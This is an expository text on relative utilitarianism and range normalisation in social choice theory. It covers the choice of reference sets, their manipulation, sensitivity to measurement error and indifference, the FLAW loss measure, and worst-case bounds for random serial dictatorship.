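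Pearce diagnoses the problem differently. He notes that IIA holds trivially when there are only two options, so his objection applies even if no one imposes it. He wants to know what each option would be like for each child, and treats preferences as clues to this. In a variant of the story, the first four children say they would probably prefer x and ask to go back to playing, while the fifth says x would cause her a deep personal crisis. Normalising over the setting captures this contrast only if the children's choices among lotteries reflect it and the setting contains suitable options for comparison.

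### Prices for students and adults

Some decisions seem to have a natural setting. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist who sells a good to students and adults, and ask whether the law should allow different prices for the two groups. Consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain, is the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they pay.

| | Different prices | Same price |
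|---|---|---|
| Price for students | $20 | $30 |
| Price for adults | $35 | $30 |
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| A student's normalised utility | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| An adult's normalised utility | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The options are all prices at or above the cost of production, which is zero in this example. Students do best at a price of zero, which would give them a surplus of $40,000, and worst at a price so high that none of them buys. A price of zero would give adults a surplus of $245,000.

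Total surplus is higher with a common price ($82,500) than with different prices ($71,250). If the two groups are equally large, normalising over the setting favours different prices, because a student loses about 0.19 from the common price and an adult gains only about 0.08. Normalising over the menu is equivalent to a majority vote, so the larger group gets the pricing it prefers.

Suppose students make up 40% of the buyers and the total demand of each group stays the same. The common price is then better by 60 to 40 if the minimum and maximum come from the menu, but different prices are still better if they come from the setting. Peitler and Schlag calculate that, using the setting, the common price would be better only if students made up less than about 29% of the buyers. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the law should be for a wide range of populations, even though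 everyone agrees on the facts and the formula.

### The cost of a wide setting

Including every option avoids the harm that leaving some out can cause. Gonczarowski and Segev quote Dhillon and Mertens as assuming a set broad enough to contain "each person's best and worst alternative". But with a set this broad, a strong wish about something the decision can't affect reduces the influence of a person's other wishes.

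Suppose Ann and Ben each want a new park near their own home, and each has a utility of 1 for the nearer site and 0 for the other. Ann also wishes that the number of stars in the Milky Way were odd, which would add 9 to her utility. If the options that set the minimum and maximum include both odd and even numbers of stars, her utilities run from 0 to 10. The nearer site is then worth 0.1 to her on the normalised scale and 1 to Ben, so under relative utilitarianism the town should build the park near Ben. This would hold even if nine people shared Ann's preferences, because their combined gain from the other site would be only 0.9.

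Ann's passionate wish for an odd number of stars makes her lose most of her say about the park. If the town could change the number of stars, the wish would give her more influence, because it would count for 0.9. Since the town can't do this, she gets nothing in return.

Ann cares less about the park than about the stars, and a defender could reply that this makes her low weight accurate. She would give up the nearer site for an extra 11% chance of an odd number of stars. But this compares two of her own wishes and doesn't show that the park matters less to her than to Ben. When the stars are not at stake, she would take the same risks for the nearer site as he would.

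Normalising only over the outcomes that the available acts might produce doesn't exclude the stars, because nobody knows whether their number is odd or even, so both are possible outcomes wherever the park is built. Normalising over the acts' expected utilities does exclude them. If odd and even are equally likely, Ann's expected utility is 5.5 with the nearer site and 4.5 with the other, so her range is 1, the same as Ben's. But this method also stretches trivial preferences to the full length of the scale. If the menu contains only x and y, it gives each of the four healthy children's preferences for one toy as much weight as the fifth child's preference for her life.

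Even a feasible option can cause the same problem. Suppose the town could spend its whole budget on a private observatory for Ann, which she would value at 10. Carl would hate this but doesn't mind where the park goes.

| | Park near Ann | Park near Ben | Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |

The two sites would tie if the observatory were not an option. Including it makes the site near Ben win easily, and Ann loses her influence over the choice because of a luxury she was never going to get. Gonczarowski and Segev's own method, which normalises over the Pareto frontier, would disregard z in Arrow's case but would still count the observatory, because no other option is as good for Ann.

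Another problem arises if the worst option for everybody is something like a painful death. A person's weight in everyday decisions then depends on how much risk of death they would accept for everyday benefits. If Ann would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 to have the park nearby, and Ben would accept up to 1 in 500, Ben's preference counts twice as much as hers. Willingness to risk death for a park is a strange reason to give someone more say in where it goes. A small error in measuring these risks could also change the decision.

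### Choosing the reference set to get a result

Whoever controls the reference set can change which option wins. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, studies this in elections where voters score the candidates and the system rescales each ballot to span the full range of scores. In one example, scores run from 0 to 2. Seven voters give candidates a, b and c scores of 2, 0 and 0. Four voters give them 0, 2 and 0, and another four give them 0, 1 and 2. Candidate a wins with 14 points, ahead of b with 12 and c with 8. If the organiser removes c, the system raises the last four voters' scores for b from 1 to 2, and b wins by 16 to 14. Without rescaling, a would still win by 14 to 12.

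Menton proves that the general problem of finding which candidates to add or remove is NP-hard, so probably no method solves it quickly in every case. This offers little protection when the list is short, because an organiser who could leave out any of five candidates has only 32 combinations to check. Counting the ballots without normalising them might not help either. Menton observes that voters who want as much influence as possible would use the full scale anyway, and they could stretch their scores again whenever the list changed.

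A planner who can choose any reference set, including options that aren't feasible, has even more freedom. Suppose 1,000 people prefer y to x and one person prefers x. The planner could choose a reference set in which x and y are that one person's best and worst options, so that this preference counts for 1. The planner could then add options that are terrible for the other 1,000 but no worse than y for the one who prefers x. This stretches the ranges of the 1,000 until each of their preferences counts for less than 0.001, so x wins. The planner can't override a unanimous preference, because everyone's weight remains positive, but with a rich enough supply of possible options, x needs only one supporter to win.

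Peitler and Schlag raise this worry about Sprumont's rule, in which the planner chooses the relevant outcomes and the axioms don't restrict that choice. They recommend using either the menu or the whole setting as the reference set, rather than tailoring it to each application. This rules out the crudest manipulation, but someone still has to decide what belongs to the setting.

In the pricing example, an official who wants a common price could argue that no seller would charge adults less than $30 or more than $35, while leaving the range of student prices unchanged. The common price would then raise an adult's normalised utility from 0 to 1 and lower a student's from 0.25 to 0.06, so relative utilitarianism would favour it if the groups were the same size. A general policy of counting every price at or above cost makes it harder to narrow a range in this way, especially if the government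 adopts the policy before anyone knows which groups will benefit.

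## When do small changes overturn the ranking?

A ranking can change even if nobody adds or deletes an option, because measurements of people's utilities are imprecise. Relative utilitarianism gives each person a weight of 1/R, where R is their utility range, so an error in R matters most when R is small.

Suppose a planner measures utilities against something outside the reference set, a month's paid holiday, which is worth 1 to each person whichever option society chooses. Ann's measured range is 0.01, meaning she would give up at most a 1% chance of the holiday to get her best option rather than her worst. Her answers are accurate only to within half a percentage point, so her range could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, and her weight anything from about 67 to 200. Ben's measured range is 0.8, and the same error leaves his weight between 1.24 and 1.26.

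Imprecise measurement of utility ranges tends to give people too much influence, especially those who care least about the decision. If Ann's true range is 0.01 and the measurement is equally likely to give 0.005 or 0.015, her average weight is about 133 instead of 100.

A small range here means one that is small compared with its error. Multiplying Ann's scale by 100 makes her range 1, give or take 0.5, but leaves her weight as uncertain as before. Asking her directly for the probabilities that define her normalised scores would fix her range at 1, but the errors would probably reappear in her scores for the options in between, because someone who barely cares whether she gets her best option or her worst has little reason to answer such questions carefully.

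### The reversal condition

Suppose Ann prefers x to y by d₁ on her scale, Ben prefers y to x by d₂ on his, and their ranges are R₁ and R₂. Option x wins if Ann's normalised gain is larger than Ben's:

d₁/R₁ > d₂/R₂, or equivalently R₁/R₂ < d₁/d₂

The ranking flips when R₁/R₂ crosses d₁/d₂. Under the rule, R₁/R₂ of Ann's units count as much as one of Ben's. Choosing x over y gives Ann d₁/d₂ units for each unit Ben loses, so the rule ranks x above y if d₁/d₂ exceeds R₁/R₂. A change of units multiplies both ratios by the same factor, so it can't cause a flip.

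A ranking's safety margin can be measured by dividing the larger normalised gain by the smaller. A margin of 1.5 means that the ratio of the ranges has to change by a factor of 1.5 before the options tie. If each true range lies within a proportion e of its estimate, the ratio can be wrong by a factor of at most (1 + e)/(1 − e). The ranking is safe if the margin is larger than this factor, so errors of up to 20% require a margin above 1.5, and errors of up to 50% require a margin above 3.

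In the next two cases, only the strength of Ben's preference differs.

| | Robust case | Fragile case |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's preference for x (d₁) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Ann's range (R₁) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ben's preference for y (d₂) | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Ben's range (R₂) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ann's normalised gain from x | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ben's normalised gain from y | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Safety margin | 4 | 1.14 |
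| Value of R₁ at which the options tie | 0.04 | 0.0114 |

x wins in both cases. In the fragile case, y would win if Ann's range were 0.012, which is well within the error of her answers. Ben's range would have to fall from 0.8 to below 0.7 to have the same effect. In the robust case, Ann's range would have to be more than four times its estimate for y to win.

A large margin doesn't make the result right. In the robust case, Ben would give up an 8% chance of the holiday to get y, while Ann would give up only a 0.4% chance to get x, yet the ranking still favours Ann by a wide margin. Anyone who thinks the holiday is worth about the same to both of them will find this result perverse.

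The condition also treats d₁ and d₂ as exact. If x and y are Ann's best and worst options, d₁ equals R₁, so her normalised gain is 1 even if we mismeasure the distance between them. The danger in the fragile case comes from a third option, possibly one that nobody wants, which makes Ann's range 0.01 instead of 0.004.

With more people, we can replace the two gains with the total normalised gain on each side. If the supporters of x gain 60 in total and the supporters of y gain 50, the margin is 1.2. Errors of 10% are just enough to reverse the ranking, but only if they all go against x. Independent errors mostly cancel in a large group, but errors shared by one side do not. For example, the supporters of y might belong to a community that dislikes gambling and answers questions about lotteries differently.

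Small changes affect the rule's additive form much less than its weights. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a planner who sometimes prefers y when nobody else does, but by at most a small amount ε on the planner's own scale. The planner's utility for every option must then lie within ε/2 of some weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. Nascimento notes that normalising people's utilities first makes no difference, because the weights can be adjusted to offset any change of scale. But like Harsanyi's theorem, this result leaves the weights open, so it doesn't determine whether Ann's should be 67 or 200.

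### The jump at indifference

The ranking is most unstable when someone's utility range shrinks to zero. When Ann and Ben first chose between x, y and z, y beat x by 1.6 to 1.2. Suppose Carl joins them but hardly cares which option they choose.

| Carl's utilities for x, y, z | His normalised scores | Total for x | Total for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
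| 0, 0.001, 0.001 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

If Carl is exactly indifferent, he has no effect. If he prefers x by 0.001, or even by a billionth, his normalised utilities range from 0 to 1 and x wins. A small error in measuring his preference could therefore change his effect on the comparison between x and y from +1 to −1.

*Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023) contains a simpler version of this jump. A person choosing between two prizes prefers the second when a number t, which ranges from 0 to 2, is below 1, and the first when t is above 1. If we give the better prize a utility of 1 and the worse prize 0, the two utilities swap abruptly as t passes 1. But we could represent the same preferences by giving the first prize a utility of t and the second a utility of 1. The difference between them then shrinks smoothly to zero as t rises to 1 and grows again afterward.

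Smoothness alone doesn't tell us how much the preference should count, so it isn't enough reason to reject range normalisation in favour of the smooth utilities. Utilities of 1 + 100(t − 1) for the first prize and 1 for the second would be just as smooth and would represent the same preferences, with differences 100 times as large.

The jump also has little to do with the range in particular, and would happen if we divided by the standard deviation instead. If the social ranking depends only on preferences, the weights must offset any change of unit, as Dhillon shows. Shrinking Carl's utilities to a thousandth of their size therefore multiplies his weight by 1,000. His influence stays the same however much we shrink his utilities, and vanishes only when they reach zero.

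### How the theorems treat indifferent people

Chichilnisky's theorem rules out full continuity, so the theorems behind relative utilitarianism must weaken continuity, omit it, or exclude the profiles that cause the problem.

Brandl weakens it by changing what counts as a small change. He measures the distance between two preferences by the largest difference between their normalised expected utilities. By this measure, a slight preference for x and a slight preference for everything except x are 1 apart, the maximum distance. He also stipulates that complete indifference has only one neighbourhood, the set of all preferences, so every preference counts as close to it.

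With this stipulation, society's ranking can change abruptly when society itself becomes indifferent, as in Börgers and Choo's example of two people whose opposed scores cancel. Carl's case is different, because society still prefers y when he is indifferent. Any preference Carl adopts counts as a small change from indifference, but some of these preferences make x win. So even this weak form of continuity, taken literally, fails for relative utilitarianism. It holds if we compare only profiles in which the same people are indifferent.

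Most of the other theorems exclude indifferent people. Börgers and Choo assume that nobody is indifferent between all lotteries and suggest that one could drop such people from the analysis. They impose no separate continuity axiom, although their approximate form of anonymity implies a weak version of one. Karni and Weymark exclude indifferent people by assuming Independent Prospects. Their measure of strength would be undefined for Carl anyway, because if his best and worst options are equally good, every probability makes him indifferent between a given option and the gamble. Peitler and Schlag include indifferent people and need no continuity axiom.

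Marchant requires continuity in the number of people. If we keep adding copies of one group to a fixed second group, society must eventually choose only options that the first group would have chosen by itself. Relative utilitarianism satisfies this condition because no member of the second group can shift the difference between two options by more than 1. The condition doesn't restrict what happens as one person's preference approaches complete indifference.

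### Is the jump a defect?

To remove the jump, a rule would have to give Carl less influence when his utility for x is 0.001 than when it is 1. But in both cases he makes the same choices among lotteries over x, y and z, always taking the one with the highest chance of x. The figure of 0.001 is meaningful only because we compared x with a holiday, which isn't in the reference set. If the holiday were in the set, Carl's range would be about 1, and his preference for x would count for about 0.001. A wider reference set therefore reduces the jump, but it has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

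Dhillon and Mertens follow Arrow in basing comparisons between people on preferences alone. If the only evidence is people's preferences over the reference set, a faint preference and a passionate one can be indistinguishable. It is then misleading to say that the rule overreacts to a tiny change, because on that evidence Carl has gone from having no preferences to having definite ones.

This defence works for planners who have that little evidence, but few do. If Carl says he wouldn't wait five minutes to get x, a planner who gives him a full range chooses to ignore what he said. Karni and Weymark could defend that choice with their ethical postulate of equal capacity, under which Carl's small range is no reason to give him less weight.

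Even so, the planner needs to know which option Carl prefers, and the fainter his preference, the harder it is to find out. An interview error could credit him with a preference for x that he doesn't have, which would be unfair to him even if treating everyone's range as equal is fair. The jump follows from the method's decision to use no other evidence, and it becomes a practical defect as soon as the evidence it does use contains errors.

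### Utilities without a maximum or minimum

A range can also be too large. If Ann's utility equals her consumption, c, and consumption has no upper limit, the formula has no maximum to use. If we substitute ever larger numbers for the maximum, her score for any given level of consumption shrinks towards 0, and in the limit she has no more influence than someone who is completely indifferent.

Whether small changes can overturn the ranking depends partly on which lotteries we allow. Nascimento describes one standard setting in which every lottery has finitely many prizes and utilities can be any numbers. Another allows all probability distributions but requires utility to be bounded. Without that bound, some lotteries would have no finite expected utility. For example, a lottery could offer a utility of 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each prize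 adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

An obvious solution is to ignore consumption above some high cut-off C. Suppose Ann's utility depends only on her own consumption c and equals c, while Ben's depends only on his and equals √c. Option x gives Ann 60 units and Ben 49, and option y gives Ann 20 and Ben 81. Moving from x to y lowers Ann's utility by 40 and raises Ben's by 2. Both have a minimum utility of 0, so Ann's utility range is C and Ben's is √C.

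| Cut-off C | Ann's normalised loss from y | Ben's normalised gain from y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | x |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 | tie |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.02 | y |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.002 | y |

The choice between x and y depends on the cut-off C, a level of consumption that neither option comes near. By the reversal condition, the ranking flips when C/√C = √C crosses 40/2 = 20, so x and y tie at C = 400. As the cut-off rises, Ben's weight relative to Ann's grows without limit because his utility grows more slowly than hers, so he wins any given disagreement once the cut-off is high enough. The cut-off would stop mattering only if their utilities grew at the same rate at very high levels of consumption.

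The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale. If Ben's utility is the logarithm of his consumption, it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a maximum at 100 units, lowering the minimum from 1 unit to 0.01 doubles his range and halves his weight, while Ann's range only grows from 99 to 99.99. Applying the rule would therefore require knowing precisely how close to zero a person's consumption could get.

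Brandl assumes that utility is bounded, which guarantees that a range exists but not that we can measure it. Suppose Ben's utility from c units is c/(c + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If we have observed his choices only up to 100 units, 91% of his range lies beyond the data. Peitler and Schlag recommend normalising over the menu when the setting doesn't provide natural bounds. This gives each person a finite range whenever the menu is finite, but the result again depends on which options are available.

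### What the remedies cost

Leaving out people whose range is below some threshold, on the grounds that they hardly care, only moves the jump. With a threshold of 0.02 on the holiday scale, increasing someone's range from 0.019 to 0.021 takes them from no weight to full weight. Leaving people out also violates the Pareto condition. If Carl falls below the threshold and everyone else is indifferent between x and y, society must be indifferent too, even though Carl prefers x. The threshold also needs a unit, because multiplying Carl's utilities by 100 could lift him over it without changing his preferences.

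A threshold based on measurement error, such as leaving out anyone whose range is less than twice its error, avoids the problem of units because a change of scale multiplies both numbers equally. But whether a person counts then depends on how careful their interview was. Ann's range of 0.01 is exactly twice its error of 0.005, so a slightly less careful interview would remove her from the sum.

A minimum range works better. We choose a floor, m, and divide each person's utilities by R or by m, whichever is larger. With a floor of 0.02 on the holiday scale, Carl, whose range is 0.001, can shift the comparison between two options by at most 0.05. His influence falls continuously to zero as he approaches indifference, but he still breaks ties, so the rule satisfies the Pareto condition.

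Adding a floor makes the method sensitive to rescaling. If we multiply Carl's utilities by 100, his range rises to 0.1, the floor no longer applies, and he regains his full influence. To prevent this, we need to measure everyone's utilities in a common unit, such as the holiday. But this assumes that a chance of the holiday is worth about as much to Carl as to Ann, and range normalisation was supposed to avoid such assumptions. The level of the floor can also decide the result. In the fragile case, a floor of 0.02 reduces Ann's normalised gain from 0.4 to 0.2, so Ben wins. If her range is still measured at 0.01, Ann wins with any floor below 0.0114.

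A more cautious planner could report intervals instead of a single total. In the fragile case, Ann's normalised gain lies between about 0.27 and 0.8, and Ben's is about 0.35, so the planner reports that the evidence doesn't settle the ranking. In the robust case, Ann's whole interval lies above Ben's gain of 0.1, so x ranks higher. This method is still invariant to rescaling, as long as each error is rescaled too. The ranking is also still transitive if it places one option above another only when that option ranks higher under every admissible set of ranges. However, the ranking is no longer complete, because some pairs of options are not ranked, even as ties.

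Intervals don't help much with people like Carl. If his range might be zero and we don't know which option he prefers, his effect on the comparison could be anything from −1 to +1. A thousand such people would leave every lead of less than 1,000 undecided, so the people who care least could block almost any conclusion. For larger ranges, the planner can publish the value at which the winner changes, which is more useful than just reporting that a case is undecided. In the fragile case, the winner depends on whether Ann's range is above or below 0.0114, and asking her a few more questions may be easier than arguing about a floor.

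## Can a normalised gain in one decision be compared with a gain in another?

Suppose Ann is choosing lunch and scores curry at 1, soup at 0.5 and salad at 0. She also needs an operation, and scores a full recovery at 1, a partial recovery at 0.5 and permanent disability at 0. Having curry instead of soup is a normalised gain of 0.5, and so is recovering fully instead of partially. Each gain is as good for her as a rise of 50 percentage points in her chance of getting the best option rather than the worst, but for lunch that means curry rather than salad, while for the operation it means a full recovery rather than permanent disability.

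Comparing gains across decisions matters to anyone who deals with more than one. A hospital manager with time to improve only one of two procedures would want to know which does more harm. We also have to compare a voting rule's failures in different elections to say how badly it can go wrong.

### Rankings leave the size open

A decision profile consists of the options in one decision and everyone's preferences over them. For each decision profile D, let S_D(x) be the sum of people's normalised utilities for option x. Multiplying every total in D by any positive number c_D doesn't change the ranking of options and lotteries.

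If c_D is 1 for both lunch and surgery, Ann's two gains are equal. If it is 1 for lunch and 10,000 for surgery, the surgical gain is 10,000 times as large. We could just as well set it to 10,000 for lunch and 1 for surgery. The ranking of lunches and the ranking of operations are the same under all these choices, so we can't use the ordering theorems to decide which choice is right. Some of their axioms relate different profiles, but only by requiring a ranking under one profile to match a ranking under another.

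Gonczarowski and Segev give several measures of loss that all rank options as relative utilitarianism does. Three of them are n − U, (n − U)/m and nⁿ − Uⁿ, where U is an option's normalised total, n is the number of people and m is the number of options. On the second measure, the same shortfall gives a smaller loss when there are more options. The third changes the ratio between losses even within one decision. With two people, totals of 1 and 1.5 give losses of 1 and 0.5 on the first measure, but 3 and 1.75 on the third.

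We can use Ann's own preferences to compare her lunch with her operation, but only if the reference set covers both. Suppose she would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of permanent disability instead of a full recovery to have curry rather than salad, and her taste in lunch doesn't depend on how the operation goes. On a scale covering every combination of lunch and recovery, having curry instead of soup is worth about 0.00005 to her, while a full rather than a partial recovery is still worth about 0.5.

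A planner who normalised the two decisions separately and added up the gains would count moving Ann from salad to curry as a gain of 1 and moving her from a full to a partial recovery as a loss of 0.5. The planner would therefore make both changes. This repeats the mistake from the fire insurance example, and if everyone shared Ann's preferences, it would violate the Pareto condition in the same way.

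Covering both the lunch and the operation in one decision doesn't help if Ann cares only about her lunch and Ben only about his operation. Relative utilitarianism still counts a gain of 0.5 from her lunch as much as a gain of 0.5 from his recovery, because each person's utility range covers only what that person cares about.

### Six axioms for a measure of loss

To compare sizes across decisions, we need axioms about the sizes themselves. Gonczarowski and Segev look for a function that gives every option and lottery in every decision profile a number, its social inefficiency, which is never negative. The best and worst options that matter in their axioms are those on the Pareto frontier. This is the set of options and lotteries that nothing else dominates, where one option dominates another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. They propose six axioms:

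- **Pareto monotonicity.** If everyone finds x at least as good as y, the loss from x is no larger than the loss from y. If someone also prefers x, it is smaller.
- **Anonymity.** Losses stay the same if people exchange preferences.
- **Expected inefficiency.** The loss from a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the losses from its prizes.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Suppose we remove some options without changing how good anyone's best option is, or how bad the worst point on the Pareto frontier is for anyone. Then the differences between the losses from the remaining options stay the same.
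- **Population-size stability.** Suppose several groups face copies of the same decision side by side. The difference in loss between choosing x in every copy and choosing y in every copy is the same as the difference in a single copy.
- **Feasibility.** In every decision profile, some option or lottery has a loss of 0.

The fourth axiom shares a name with Arrow's condition, but it applies only when the removal leaves two reference points unchanged, and it preserves differences in loss rather than just an order.

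Their theorem states that a function satisfies all six axioms if and only if it is a positive multiple of one particular measure, with the same multiple for every decision profile. To compute the measure, let hᵢ and lᵢ be person i's highest and lowest utilities on the Pareto frontier. The average normalised utility of option x is

V(x) = (1/n) × the sum over all n people of (uᵢ(x) − lᵢ) / (hᵢ − lᵢ)

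and the loss from x is the highest V of any option minus V(x). Gonczarowski and Segev call this the Frontier-normalized Loss in Average Welfare, or FLAW.

The proof begins much like that of Harsanyi's theorem. Pareto monotonicity, expected inefficiency and feasibility imply that in each decision profile, the loss from an option is the highest available weighted sum of utilities minus that option's weighted sum. The fourth axiom is needed to prevent the weights from differing between decision profiles.

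The argument starts with a reference decision that has one option for each person, which is best for that person and worst for everyone else, plus an option that is worst for everybody. Moving from the last option to Ann's own option helps only Ann, so it reduces the loss by exactly her weight. We can add these options to any other decision profile, making Ann's option as good for her as her best option there and as bad for the others as their worst points on the frontier, and doing the same for everyone else's option. The additions change neither of the two reference points, so Ann's weight must be the same in the enlarged decision as in the reference decision. Each added option is no better for anyone than some option already available, so removing the additions does not change the losses from the rest.

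Anonymity then gives everyone in a group of a given size equal weight, and population-size stability relates losses in groups of different sizes. If we drop population-size stability, 2ⁿ times FLAW, where n is the number of people, satisfies the other five axioms. It ranks options as FLAW does, but it makes a given average loss count 256 times as much in a group of ten as in a group of two. If we drop feasibility instead, we could add 1 to every loss, which preserves the differences between losses but changes their ratios. A loss of 0.2 would then no longer be twice a loss of 0.1.

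### Adding a dominated option

In the next example, Ann and Ben choose between a, b and c, and then someone adds d. Both prefer b to d, so d is dominated and the Pareto frontier doesn't change. For comparison, the last row uses the corresponding average loss for relative utilitarianism, which normalises over all the options.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −3 |
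| Ben's utility | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss before adding d, both measures | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | |
| FLAW after adding d | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| Relative utilitarian loss after adding d | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.875 |

Before d is available, a, b and c are all on the frontier, so the two measures agree. Option b has the highest average, 0.65, while a and c average 0.5. Adding d stretches Ann's range over all options from 1 to 4. Her scores for a, b and c become 1, 0.9 and 0.75, so c now has the highest average. Her range on the frontier is still 1, so FLAW gives a, b and c the same losses as before. It gives d a loss of 2.15, because a dominated option can lie far below the frontier range used as the unit.

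Relative utilitarianism therefore violates the fourth axiom. Adding d changes neither reference point, but the difference in loss between a and c grows from 0 to 0.375. Gonczarowski and Segev note that this is the only one of the six axioms that every measure based on the relative utilitarian ranking must violate. If the axiom refers to each person's worst option overall instead of their worst point on the frontier, only the measure in the last row satisfies all six. Relative utilitarianism can therefore have a unique measure of loss across decisions, but only if d is allowed to affect the losses. This version of the theorem holds for any number of people and options, unlike Dhillon and Mertens's.

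FLAW answers Arrow's objection about deleting inferior options, but it introduces a new problem: a small change in one person's utility can make losses jump. Suppose Ben comes to like d more. While his utility for d is at most 1, c dominates d, and d has no effect on the losses from a, b and c. At 1.01, d becomes Ben's best option and joins the frontier, so Ann's lowest utility on the frontier drops from 0 to −3. The loss from b jumps from 0 to about 0.07 and c becomes the best option, although Ann hates d as much as before and Ben barely prefers it to c.

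The measure also depends on a conflict for its unit. If everyone agrees that one vaccine is the best option, that option is the whole frontier, everyone's range on it is 0, and the formula divides by zero. Gonczarowski and Segev exclude every decision profile in which someone is indifferent along the entire frontier, because they consider that such a person plays no real part in the conflict. This makes sense for dividing things up, but it leaves out decisions in which a bad choice would harm everyone, where one might most want to know the size of a loss.

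### What it means for two losses to be equal

Suppose a, b and c are dishes that Ann and Ben could share for lunch. In another decision, they are ways of dividing scarce surgery time between Ann and Ben. If the utilities in both decisions have the same pattern as in the table, a has a loss of 0.15 in both. The axioms require this, because they imply that renaming the options can't change the losses, and the two decision profiles differ only in the names of their options.

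Gonczarowski and Segev give ratios of losses a meaning in terms of social preference. Within one decision, if the loss from x is a quarter of the loss from y, society is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery with a 25% chance of y and a 75% chance of the best option. To compare losses across two decisions, they combine all the options into one larger decision. In it, each person's best options from the two original decisions are equally good, and so are their worst points on the two frontiers. If the losses from dish a and operating plan a are equal, society is then indifferent between a coin toss that yields dish a or the best operating plan and one that yields the best dish or operating plan a.

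When two decisions don't fit together in this way, a third decision that fits with both can link them. If the numbers of people differ, Gonczarowski and Segev duplicate each group until the groups are the same size.

These constructions make the ratios precise, but they don't show that the meal matters as much as the operation. The larger decision stipulates that Ann's favourite dish is as good for her as her favourite operating plan, though she presumably doesn't value them equally. Her real preferences over meals and operations would form a different decision profile, with different losses. The numbers are better suited to judging how well a procedure resolves conflicts than to deciding which conflict is more urgent.

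### Random serial dictatorship

Gonczarowski and Segev use FLAW in this way to judge random serial dictatorship, a common procedure for allocating things like student rooms or school places without money. With as many objects as people, each person in a random order takes their favourite remaining object. Nobody can gain by lying about their ranking, and no exchange of objects afterwards could help someone without hurting someone else. Before the order is drawn, however, everyone might prefer a different lottery.

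Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl rank three rooms in the same order. Ann and Ben score them at 1, 0.9 and 0, and Carl scores them at 1, 0.1 and 0. Random serial dictatorship gives everyone a one-third chance of each room, which is worth about 0.63 to Ann and Ben and 0.37 to Carl. Another lottery gives Carl an even chance of the first or third room, and gives Ann and Ben each a one-half chance of the second room and a one-quarter chance of each of the others. Everyone prefers this lottery, which is worth 0.7 to Ann and Ben and 0.5 to Carl. The total rises from about 1.63 to 1.9, the highest possible, so the average loss per person falls from about 0.09 to 0.

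For each procedure, Gonczarowski and Segev consider the worst case, meaning the largest average loss over all numbers of people and all their possible preferences. They prove two bounds:

- The worst-case loss of random serial dictatorship is at most ln 2, about 0.693.
- For n people, the worst-case loss of any mechanism that uses only their rankings is at least ½ − 1/n, which approaches 0.5 as n grows.

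Since 0.5 is about 72% of 0.693, no mechanism based on rankings can have a worst-case loss more than about 28% below that of random serial dictatorship. The 28% is the relative difference between two worst-case losses, not a limit on the share of available welfare that random serial dictatorship can lose. The first bound would allow an average loss of as much as 69% of a person's range. For particular preferences, another mechanism could still do much better. The theorem doesn't cover mechanisms that also use information about how strongly people prefer one object to another.

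The second bound comes from people who have the same ranking but very different intensities of preference. Suppose 100 people all rank 100 objects from 1 to 100. Person 1 cares only about getting object 1, person 2 is almost as happy with object 2, and so on, up to person 100, who would be happy with any of them. A mechanism that uses only rankings can't distinguish between these people. If it treats them alike, it assigns the objects at random, and the average normalised utility is about 0.5. Giving each person the object with their own number would raise the average to about 0.99, so the average loss is about 0.49. If the mechanism favours some people, there is a way to distribute these preferences among them that makes the average loss at least as large.

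Gonczarowski and Segev prove the first bound by adapting a proof from *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014). The loss is largest when everyone values each object at nearly 0 or nearly 1. Suppose the best allocation gives k people an object worth nearly 1 to them. Each turn removes at most two people from the group still waiting with their object available, namely the person who picks and the person who should have received the object picked. After t turns, at least k − 2t people remain in this group, so the next person to pick is one of them with a probability of at least (k − 2t)/(n − t). Adding up these probabilities gives a lower bound on the expected total. The shortfall is largest when k = n, where it is about 0.693n.

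The 28% depends on using the same unit of FLAW in every decision, but not on which unit, because doubling every loss doubles both worst cases. If we multiplied FLAW by 2ⁿ instead, the worst-case losses would grow without limit as n increased, so there would be no finite worst cases to compare.

The method can also measure the loss from a particular allocation. This requires finding each person's worst object on the frontier. Gonczarowski and Segev start from the person's least favourite object and work upwards, checking for each object whether everyone else could simultaneously get something they prefer to it. The first object that passes is the person's worst on the frontier. A computer can carry out this search quickly, even though checking whether an efficient allocation could give a particular object to a particular person is NP-complete.

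### Other choices of zero and unit

Differences in utility need only a common unit, but ratios also need a zero. Several other measures of how far an outcome falls short are ratios, and they differ in how their unit and zero are chosen.

| Measure | Zero | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| FLAW | The option with the highest total | Each person's range on the Pareto frontier |
| Share of the best total, for allocations | Each person's worst object | Each person's range over all objects |
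| Distortion of voting rules | A utility of 0, fixed in advance | The sum of each person's utilities |
| Approximate Pareto optimality | A utility of 0, fixed in advance | None needed |
| Social utility efficiency | A randomly chosen candidate | The gap between the random and the best candidate |
| Invariant price of anarchy | A baseline, such as not travelling | None needed |

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues studied the same allocation mechanism as Gonczarowski and Segev, under the name random priority. They found that, in the worst case, the share of the best possible total it achieves shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. No mechanism under which people do best by reporting their preferences truthfully can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if people also report how strong those preferences are.

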